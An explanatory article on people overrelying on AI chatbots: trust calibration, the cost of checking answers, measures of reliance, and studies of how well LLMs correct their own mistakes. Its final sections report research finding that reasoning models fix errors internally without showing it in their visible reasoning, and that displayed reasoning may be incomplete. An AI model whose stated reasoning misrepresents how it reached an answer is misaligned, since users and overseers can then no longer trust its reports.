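# Overreliance on AI systems that seem to understand but miss their own errors

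## Trust, reliance and errors that go unreported

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's wrong output when the user could have checked or rejected it. Researchers who study how people work with machines first described the problem in cockpits, ships and factories. Much of the newer work concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce answers in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run on them. LLMs answer many questions correctly, but their wrong answers are just as fluent and often show no sign of error, so users have little basis for deciding how much to believe.

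On 30 May 2025 the Dutch public broadcaster NOS asked Microsoft's Copilot, "Who is the Pope?" Copilot replied that the current pope was Francis, born Jorge Mario Bergoglio, and cited the Dutch Wikipedia. The next line gave the date of Francis's death, 21 April 2025. Leo XIV had already succeeded him. The reply did not connect the two statements or caution the reader.

The exchange comes from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of four chatbots and found significant accuracy problems in 20% of them. ChatGPT and Gemini made the same mistake about the pope in the same week, and their replies lacked the death date that might have alerted a reader. Newer models have since replaced those models, but this kind of error persists. In 2026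 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that chatbots answered many of the 22 graded questions accurately but sometimes presented outdated information as current.

A pocket calculator shows an error message when someone divides by zero. It can't catch a mistyped digit, but an ordinary result is correct for the numbers entered, so the absence of an error message is some evidence that the answer is right. A colleague who had missed the news might have said "Francis, I think, but I'm not sure", and the listener would have looked it up. Copilot's reply gave no such warning, and a reader could not safely take the lack of one as evidence that the answer was right.

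### What users think and what they do

Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to help in a situation where it could fail the user, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. This distinction owes a good deal to Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in Automation*, which applied research on trust between people to machines. Other scholars had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See worry that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload and operators' confidence in their own skill. They prefer a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

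Circumstances often keep people's reliance on a system from matching their trust in it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than doing the job by hand. With LLMs, the opposite case, in which people rely on a system they don't fully trust, probably matters more. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A student with an hour left before a deadline may suspect that a chatbot's summary contains mistakes and hand it in anyway.

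Surveys hint that people may rely on AI answers without fully trusting them. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links in its answers. These figures can't be compared directly because they come from different surveys, and a person who ignores a link may check the answer some other way or have no great need for it to be right. Still, calling an answer "good enough" is not the same as saying you trust it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of overreliance, and a campaign that taught people to say they distrust chatbots might not change their behaviour.

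When a user either takes or leaves a single answer, four outcomes are possible.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Correct reliance on the system | Underreliance, if the output would have helped |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance, if the user could have rejected or checked it | Correct reliance on oneself |

Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance only if the user could reasonably have caught the error. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a programmer overrelies by accepting LLM-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to spot it. A traveller who believes a chatbot's wrong information about a closed road, with no other source to hand, is just unlucky. The boundary is not sharp, because a user can check almost any answer with enough effort, and how much effort is reasonable depends on the stakes.

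Reducing overreliance also makes little sense as a goal on its own. A person who rejects everything an LLM produces never overrelies on it, but gets no benefit from it either. Suppose a warning label halves the number of wrong answers that people accept. The label's overall benefit still depends on how many right answers it leads them to reject.

The table also leaves out two complications that researchers have to deal with when they measure reliance. A ten-sentence answer with one false date doesn't fit in any single cell. And a user who already believed what the chatbot says has agreed with it, which is not quite the same as relying on it.

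### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The vocabulary of over- and underreliance goes back to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on how people work with automation. They define *use* as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. They write that trust, mental workload and risk influence this decision, but that it is hard to predict because these factors interact strongly and people differ widely.

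Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance *misuse*. They don't imply bad intentions, though in current discussion of AI safety the word usually means using a system to do harm on purpose. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often forget how rare the dangerous condition is when they decide how sensitive an alarm should be. For example, if a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights will sound about eleven times in a thousand flights, and about ten of those alarms will be false. A crew used to false alarms may well ignore the real one. Similarly, if a chatbot attached the same caution to every reply, readers would learn to skip it.

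*Abuse*, unlike the rest, is committed by designers and managers rather than the user. They automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and the operator is left with whatever the machine does not do. A modern case would be a company that has an LLM draft its letters to customers and gives one clerk the job of approving several hundred an hour. If the clerk lets through a false statement they could have caught, that is overreliance by the definition above, but the cause lies mostly with whoever set the quota. Parasuraman and Riley make the general point that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

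They add that misuse can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Later researchers call the first problem automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The second problem is called automation bias, which means favouring an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgment.

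Overreliance can lead to commission errors, in which people follow a wrong suggestion, as when a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis for an LLM's incorrect one. It can also lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not point it out. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. An editor who asks a chatbot to find the mistakes in an article and prints one it missed makes the same kind of error, with less serious consequences.

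### When trust is appropriate

Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust in an automated system matches the system's capability. Lee and See plot capability on the horizontal axis of a graph and trust on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line where the two match. Overtrust is above the diagonal and tends to produce misuse, while distrust is below it and tends to produce disuse. For example, if an LLM answers 80% of questions about tenancy law correctly, a tenant who expects it to be right almost every time overtrusts it, and one who expects it to be right half the time distrusts it.

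Trust can match capability on average and still be wrong for particular tasks, so Lee and See add the idea of resolution, meaning how finely trust follows changes in capability. When resolution is low, a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. In the EBU study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem (leaving aside problems with sources), compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. A reader who gives both answers the same moderate trust may be about right overall, but believes the earthquake figures too readily and doubts the football answer too much.

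Functional specificity is high when a person trusts or doubts particular functions of a system instead of the whole. In the same study, all four chatbots, including Gemini, had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22% of answers, but 72% of Gemini's answers had significant problems with sources, against 24% or less for the others. It therefore made sense to trust Gemini's facts about as much as the other chatbots' but to be suspicious of its references. Someone who judged Gemini only as a whole would have misjudged one or the other.

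Temporal specificity is high when trust keeps up with changes from one moment or situation to the next. A chatbot that named Francis as pope was right in March 2025 and wrong in June. Accuracy can also depend on place. Full Fact found that several chatbots gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied in all four nations, so the same answer could deserve a good deal of trust from a reader in England and very little from one in Scotland.

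People who trust automation readily may not be the ones most at risk of overrelying on it. In one experiment that Lee and See describe in their review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. One experiment does not establish this, but it is evidence against treating overreliance as a kind of gullibility.

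Lee and See's 2004 definitions apply fairly well to LLMs, but their graph is harder to use. An autopilot has a limited set of modes, and a pilot can learn what each of them does. An LLM accepts any question, so its capability varies with the kind of question, and for most kinds nobody has measured it. Users have to estimate it from experience. Lee and See list a system's past performance among the main grounds for trust, alongside how it works and what its designers made it for. But a user who never finds out that an answer was wrong will remember it as a success. The system's track record then looks better than it is, so even trust that matches the record will be too high.

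### Detecting, repairing and reporting an error

Much therefore depends on what the system can do about its own mistakes. The common claim that LLMs "cannot self-correct" conflates at least three abilities. A system detects an error if something in its processing distinguishes the wrong answer from right ones. It repairs the error if it replaces the wrong answer with a correct one. It reports the error if it tells the user that the answer is wrong or doubtful.

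A system can have the ability to detect, repair or report errors without having the other two. In programming, for example, a failed test shows that the code is wrong but not how to fix it. Repairing an error without reporting it can be harmful too. If a chatbot corrects a figure in its fourth reply without mentioning that its first reply gave a different one, a user who has already acted on the first figure may never notice. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes resembles reporting but involves no detection, since it applies equally to every answer. A model that changes its answer whenever a user asks "are you sure?" will repair some errors by accident, but it will also replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

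When an AI system gives no warning, it is often impossible to tell from outside whether it failed to detect a problem or detected it and didn't report it. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Some answers showed risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, and only 9% of those answers warned the shopper away. Either failure could explain the missing warnings. Changing how the models word their answers might be enough if they had detected the bad sites, but it can't make them report a risk they never detected.

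Detection, repair and reporting each have to be tested for a particular model on a particular task, since results on one task may be a poor guide to results on another. To test detection, researchers can give a model a mixture of right and wrong answers and see how well it sorts them. To test repair, they can compare accuracy before and after revision, but they have to count the correct answers that the revision ruined. To test reporting, they can compare the warnings users saw with the errors in the answers. An LLM that writes a program and runs it may get an error message from the computer, much as the person with the calculator does. It gets no such message when it answers a question about the pope. It can look the answer up, but Copilot's reply cited the same Wikipedia page for the claim that Francis was pope and for the date of his death.

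## When relying on a fallible system makes sense, and how misplaced reliance is measured

Checking every answer would catch more errors, but it would also take time and money. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an LLM whether a tax rule applies to the shop. The shopkeeper can accept the answer, check it before acting on it, or reject it and pay a bookkeeper. The sensible choice depends on the chance that the answer is right (p), the loss from acting on a wrong answer (L), the time and money a check takes (c), and the chance that a check finds and fixes an error when there is one (d).

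Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Checking costs c straight away, and some errors survive the check, so its expected cost is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore cheaper than accepting when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. If the LLM is right 95% of the time, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and a check costs $20 and fixes 60% of errors, then each check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $30, which is more than it costs. If the LLM is right 98% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of only $12, which is less than it costs.

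Rejecting the AI's answer makes sense when the alternative costs less than either accepting or checking it. In the table below, the alternative is a bookkeeper, who costs $60 a question, including the expected cost of the bookkeeper's mistakes.

| LLM's accuracy | Accept | Check | Reject | Cheapest choice | Wrong LLM answers acted on, per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $150 | $80 | $60 | Reject | 0 |
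| 95% | $50 | $40 | $60 | Check | 20 |
| 97% | $30 | $32 | $60 | Accept | 30 |
| 98% | $20 | $28 | $60 | Accept | 20 |

When the system's accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, checking its answers is no longer worth the cost, so the shopkeeper stops checking and acts on more wrong answers than before. The shopkeeper is still better off, because the cost per question falls from $40 to $30. The switch comes at an accuracy of about 96.7%, where accepting and checking cost the same.

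The inequality also shows roughly which errors a user could reasonably be expected to catch. At 98% accuracy, checking a thousand answers would cost $20,000 and catch 12 of the 20 errors, saving $12,000. It would be odd to accuse the shopkeeper of overreliance for skipping those checks.

This excuse works only if L includes everyone's losses. Suppose the user is a clerk who approves letters to customers and personally loses $100 when a $1,000 error gets through. At 95% accuracy, a check saves the clerk $3 on average but takes effort worth $20, so it is rational for the clerk to skip it even though that is bad for the customers.

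The stakes also matter a great deal. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* describes a robotic car that decides correctly 99.99% of the time, but on one day in a hundred the driver must grab the wheel to avoid a crash. Watching the road feels unrewarding on the other ninety-nine days, but the driver still needs to do it. In the shopkeeper's case, raising L from $1,000 to $1 million would raise the reliability at which checking is no longer worthwhile from 96.7% to about 99.997%. People who get used to a reliable system may relax well before it reaches that level.

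The calculation assumes that the user knows p, but users of an LLM seldom do. A shopkeeper who believes that the LLM is right 98% of the time when the true figure is 95% will skip the checks and lose $10 a question. One who believes the figure is 95% when it is 98% will check and lose $8 a question. The calculation also assumes that checks do no harm. If a check wrongly overturns one right answer in a hundred, and each of those mistakes also costs $1,000, the benefit of checking at 95% accuracy drops from $30 to $20.50. If it overturns two in a hundred, checking isn't worth it.

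### What a warning is worth

Suppose the shopkeeper's LLM is still right 95% of the time but now flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones with a warning. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. The error rate is therefore about 30% among the 135 flagged answers and 1.2% among the 865 unflagged ones. On average, a check prevents about $178 of losses on a flagged answer and $7 on an unflagged one.

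The shopkeeper should check the flagged answers and accept the rest. This costs an average of $28.70 per answer, with $2.70 for checks and $26 for the remaining errors, compared with $50 for checking nothing and $40 for checking everything. Warnings also help at 98% accuracy. With the same flagging rates, checking only flagged answers costs about $12.70 per answer instead of $20 and roughly halves the number of errors that get through.

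With warnings this good, the lack of a warning would also be informative. But if the LLM flagged only 20% of its errors, about 4.5% of unflagged answers would be wrong, and the shopkeeper would still need to check them. Someone who trusted unflagged answers without checking would pay $46.10 per answer, more than it would cost to check everything.

Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer instead of a warning. Researchers check these scores for calibration, meaning whether they match how often the answers are right, and for discrimination, meaning whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

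Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups with similar confidence and, for each group, take the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose an LLM gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, of which 510 are right, and 400 answers at 70% confidence, of which 280 are right. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points. The result depends somewhat on how researchers choose the groups, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one group cancel out.

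The shopkeeper could use a well-calibrated confidence score as p in the inequality, checking any answer that scores below 96.7% and accepting the rest. But an LLM that is right 95% of the time and attaches "95% sure" to every answer has an ECE of zero, even though its scores don't help the shopkeeper choose which answers to check.

Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The LLM that always reports 95% confidence scores 0.5. The warnings in the shopkeeper's example score 0.85, because only the wrong answer carries a warning in 72% of pairs and the two answers tie in another 26%. The cost fell from $40 to $28.70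 because of this discrimination.

Good discrimination doesn't guarantee good calibration either. An LLM that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one has a perfect AUC of 1. But if three in ten of its answers are wrong, its ECE is about 30 points, and a user who took those confidence levels at face value would accept every error.

### Complacency and the best rate of monitoring

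A missed error is weak evidence of carelessness if letting some errors through can be sensible. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, made a similar objection to the idea of automation complacency. *Complacency*, an article on the website of the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that the label is used "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault.

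They argue that an operator with several instruments to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time. Even someone who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be reading the fuel gauge when the engine fails. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look at an instrument, then show that the real operator looked less often.

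*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automatic. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the strategy with the lowest penalty. Unlike in the shopkeeper's case, that strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people whose automation was highly and constantly reliable had monitored less efficiently. But those people became more efficient over time, which the researchers consider inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for their poor monitoring.

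Defenders of the concept can reply that they don't always need to know the exact optimum. If the same monitoring strategy is best for two groups and one group's monitoring has worse results overall, that group has fallen short of that strategy, whatever the reason. Some tasks also have an obvious minimum amount of checking. A lawyer can't verify a quotation without opening the source, so one who files the quotation without doing so has checked too little by any plausible standard.

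The reply is less convincing for the link between complacency and competing tasks in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Checking the automation takes attention away from those tasks, so a sensible operator would also check it less often. Moray and Inagaki seem right that missed failures alone are weak evidence of complacency, but this is a reason to measure complacency differently rather than to drop the idea.

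Researchers can more easily calculate the ideal use of an aid when it gives advice on separate decisions. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, compares people's use of an aid with the statistically best use. People did better with an aid that was right 85% or 96% of the time than with one that was right 60% of the time, but they came closest to the ideal with the least reliable aid. This is because the best way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it, which takes little skill, while better aids provide more useful information that people can fail to use.

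### Why agreement is not overreliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's advice. It can't show overreliance, because people may reach the same answer on their own and the advice may be right. To deal with the first problem, researchers borrowed the judge–advisor design from psychologists who study how people take advice from each other. A person, called the judge, answers a question alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 had people answer before seeing the advice.

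Having people answer before they see the AI's advice gives researchers a baseline, but it reduces the number of useful cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer matches the advice. They therefore often use the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. This measure does not account for whether the AI was right.

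Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate two kinds of disagreement between a person and an AI. Among the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share in which the person switches to the right answer. Among the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person keeps the right answer. One minus RSR is the rate at which people abandon correct answers after wrong advice.

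Suppose Anna and Bram answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 60 right before seeing any advice. The AI gets 80 right, including 50 that each person got right and 30 that each got wrong. Each person therefore disagrees with the AI on 40 questions, with the AI right on 30 and the person right on 10. Each switches to the AI's answer 18 times. Anna goes from wrong to right 15 times and from right to wrong 3 times, while Bram goes from wrong to right 8 times and from right to wrong 10 times.

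| Measure | Anna | Bram |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 78% | 78% |
| Switch fraction | 45% | 45% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 50% | 27% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 70% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 58% |

Agreement and switching can't tell the two apart, even though the advice helped Anna and left Bram worse off than before.

RAIR and RSR need to be read together. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI text classifier. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on 8, although its usual accuracy was 86%. Without explanations, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%, which means that people followed 28% of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct answer and 30% of the right advice that contradicted a wrong one. The researchers took the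 high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people seem to have mostly kept their own answers, largely regardless of whether the advice was good.

Another group saw the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. Their RAIR was 39% and their RSR 69%, so they followed 39% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong advice. They seem to have become modestly better at telling the two apart, but the evidence is weak. If the explanations did nothing, a difference in RAIR that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

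A score for "appropriate reliance" can also rise without people getting better at recognising errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People followed the AI more often with explanations, but the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If an AI is right more than half the time, almost anything that makes people follow it more will raise such a score.

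### Following too often and following at the wrong times

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that, to complement an AI system, a person has to follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct. That requires some way of knowing which ones are correct. A person may follow advice too often, too rarely, or about the right number of times but on the wrong occasions.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems. It starts from a contradiction in earlier research. People with an AI adviser often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

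Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the chance that the person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare it with the level of a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best use of it. A person overrelies if their level is higher than this benchmark and underrelies if it is lower. By this definition, a person can accept a wrong answer without overrelying.

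Suppose an ideal judge could tell from the information on the screen whether the person or the AI was right in each disagreement. This judge would follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements and score 90%. Anna and Bram each followed it in 18, so both underrelied, even though Bram accepted every piece of wrong advice that contradicted a correct answer. An ideal judge who could follow the AI only 18 times would have scored 78%. Both therefore lost 12 points by following the AI too rarely (reliance loss, in Guo and colleagues' terms). Anna lost another 6 points and Bram another 20 by following it on the wrong questions (discrimination loss).

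It's hard to know in practice how well an ideal judge could do, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate, and they report that their conclusions hold with either. They reanalysed an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the Law School Admission Test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations brought no improvement because they made people overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but find that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, help in spotting the AI's errors might have improved people's performance much more than a warning to trust it less.

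In another experiment they reanalysed, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that an ideal judge would have gained very little from the human's opinion. Accepting nearly all of the AI's answers was therefore close to the best policy, even though it would have looked like overreliance every time the AI was wrong.

All of these measures suit questions with a few fixed answers. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between them:

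(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their initial estimate toward the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. If a homeowner expects a repair to cost $2,000, an LLM says $3,000 and the homeowner settles on $2,600, the weight is 0.6. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that, unlike agreement or switching, this measure works when answers lie on a continuous scale. Like the switch fraction, though, it doesn't on its own measure whether following the advice helped. If the bill comes to $2,900, the advice reduces the homeowner's error from $900 to $300. If it comes to $2,100, the advice increases the error from $100 to $500.

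The judge–advisor design fits chatbots less well than it fits an AI that labels hotel reviews, because people often ask a chatbot something when they have no answer of their own. Even when they do guess first, RSR excludes cases where both the guess and the chatbot are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because they see a major ethical difference between an AI talking someone out of a right answer and a person being unable to solve the problem anyway. But someone who doesn't know a drug dose and accepts a wrong one from a chatbot may well have been able to look up the right one. An older approach that Raees and Papangelis describe would count accepting the wrong dose as overreliance.

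The evidence also comes mostly from people with little at stake. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. A crowd worker who earns a few cents for each correct answer has little reason to spend five minutes checking an answer. It may therefore be hard to tell misplaced trust from a sensible decision not to check.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that final results can't distinguish active, rational reliance from blind compliance, so they studied how people reached those results. They planted plausible false information in an LLM's replies and logged the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used it for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. Those who let little of the false information into their work tended to read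 the task carefully at the start and to edit what they pasted. Those who let in more copied whole sections and returned to the LLM's replies often. Some of them hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but accepted the false information anyway.

These are correlations, and copying a whole section may be careless or a reasonable way to save time. The researchers also set the time limits so that participants would need the LLM's help to finish. Each check takes up a larger share of the available time when the deadline is tight, so time pressure may have caused part of the overreliance they recorded.

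## How well AI systems find and correct their own mistakes

An AI system can do some of the checking for the user by reviewing its own answer, which costs far less than the shopkeeper's $20. Like any check, though, this review can change right answers to wrong ones as well as fix mistakes.

### Answer, critique, revision

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether that answer was right. Usually, the model answers a question, is prompted to review its answer and list any problems, and is then prompted to answer the question again using that critique. This cycle can repeat.

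Early reports of self-correction were encouraging, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of the gains depended on access to the correct answers. The software in those experiments compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as they matched, so revision could raise accuracy but never lower it. Even random guessing improves under this rule. Someone who guesses at four-option questions gets 25% right, but gets 50% right if allowed to guess again from the remaining options whenever the first guess is wrong. This check isn't possible outside an experiment, where people use the model because they don't already have the correct answer.

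Revision with an answer key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 75.8% to 89.7%, but one round of revision without the key cut it to 38.1%. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and fell to 91.5% after one round without it. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was right. The wrong options in the commonsense test often looked relevant to the question, so asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems may have pushed it towards one of them.

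Some other gains came from unfair comparisons. In one writing task, the critique prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0% on the mathematics problems, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

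*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey published the following year, reached a similar conclusion. It found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks. Prompting did work on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the answer breaks into parts that the model can check one by one. The survey identified the critique as the bottleneck, since models revised well when they had reliable feedback. Both works describe models from 2024 or earlier, and later experiments have produced quite different results.

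### The same error in a different place

A model may write a poor critique because it lacks the knowledge to see the error, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In the second case, the reply already contains the mistake, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, and the model continues writing from there. If the model corrects the error only when it is in the user's message, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it fails to correct its own reply.

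Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's output / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when the error is in its own output instead of the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user made the error, but in 28% when the error is in its own output, its blind spot is 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. None of them was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The errors ranged from slips in trivial sums to real mistakes from LLM-written solutions to mathematics problems.

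Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word hints that something may be wrong but gives no information about what the error is or how to fix it. The models must therefore have already had most of what they needed to correct it, so Tsui regards the ability as latent rather than absent. The blind spot likely comes from their training. In several common collections of example conversations, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. When Tsui trained one model further on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

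This is good evidence that the ability exists, but not that one word would fix most errors in ordinary use. Every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the 89.3% figure doesn't count any right answers that adding "Wait" might spoil. The planted mistakes were also ones that the models could often correct. In a further test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. They had the knowledge to catch at least that share, but the result suggests that the latent ability may cover only a small part of the mistakes users meet.

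### Models that backtrack

Reasoning models often write "wait" without being prompted. Their training rewards correct final answers regardless of how the model reaches them, and the examples they learn from often include reconsidering earlier steps. Tsui found little or no blind spot in these models. After an error in its own output, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached the right answer in 56.7% of cases, rising to 90.2% when "Wait" was added. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, did so in 90.8% of cases. Much of the revision that researchers once had to request in a separate prompt now happens before the user sees an answer.

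Models sometimes correct a mistake without showing the correction in their visible reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models. In one case the mistake carried through to a conclusion of $20, but the model's final answer was $18, which was correct. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right answer with the mistake still uncorrected in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, a small model from another family, openly backtracked in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on harder problems.

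Phan and colleagues used newly written problems to check whether the models had remembered the answers to well-known test questions. In another test, they hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning, so that the models could not ignore it and start again. The pattern persisted in both tests. The researchers infer that the models detect the mistake internally without mentioning it in what they write.

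This is hardly reassuring. When the researchers planted no errors, wrong reasoning led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. The difference is probably because a planted error interrupts work the model can do well, while its own errors tend to occur where it is weak.

Newer and larger models also detect problems that they then fail to fix. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in a picture. Depending on the model, there was no effective revision in 32.7% to 66.9% of the reasoning records where the model had detected a conflict between its answer and the clues. Models also found a better interpretation and then dropped it between 7.7% and 60.2% of the time.

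Even so, every model's final answers were right more often than its first answers, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones. The figures on noticed conflicts are less certain because they cover only the reasoning a model displays. GPT-5.6 Sol displayed about 105 characters per puzzle, which is unlikely to be all of its reasoning.

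### Why some answers are easier to correct

Revision without outside help worked better by 2026 than it had in 2023, but the benefit depended heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on six benchmarks. The clearest gains were on logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver has to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. A proposed solution can be checked in a single pass through the list, even though finding one may take a long search.

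Revision removed an average of 65.66% of the errors on these puzzles. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it corrected 10.56% of all its answers and changed 9.32% from right to wrong. Only 34.16% of its first answers were right, so it lost more than a quarter of its right answers and corrected about a sixth of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 1.24 points, which could easily be chance. A user who saw the model change an answer would therefore have had little reason to prefer the new answer. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and may do better.

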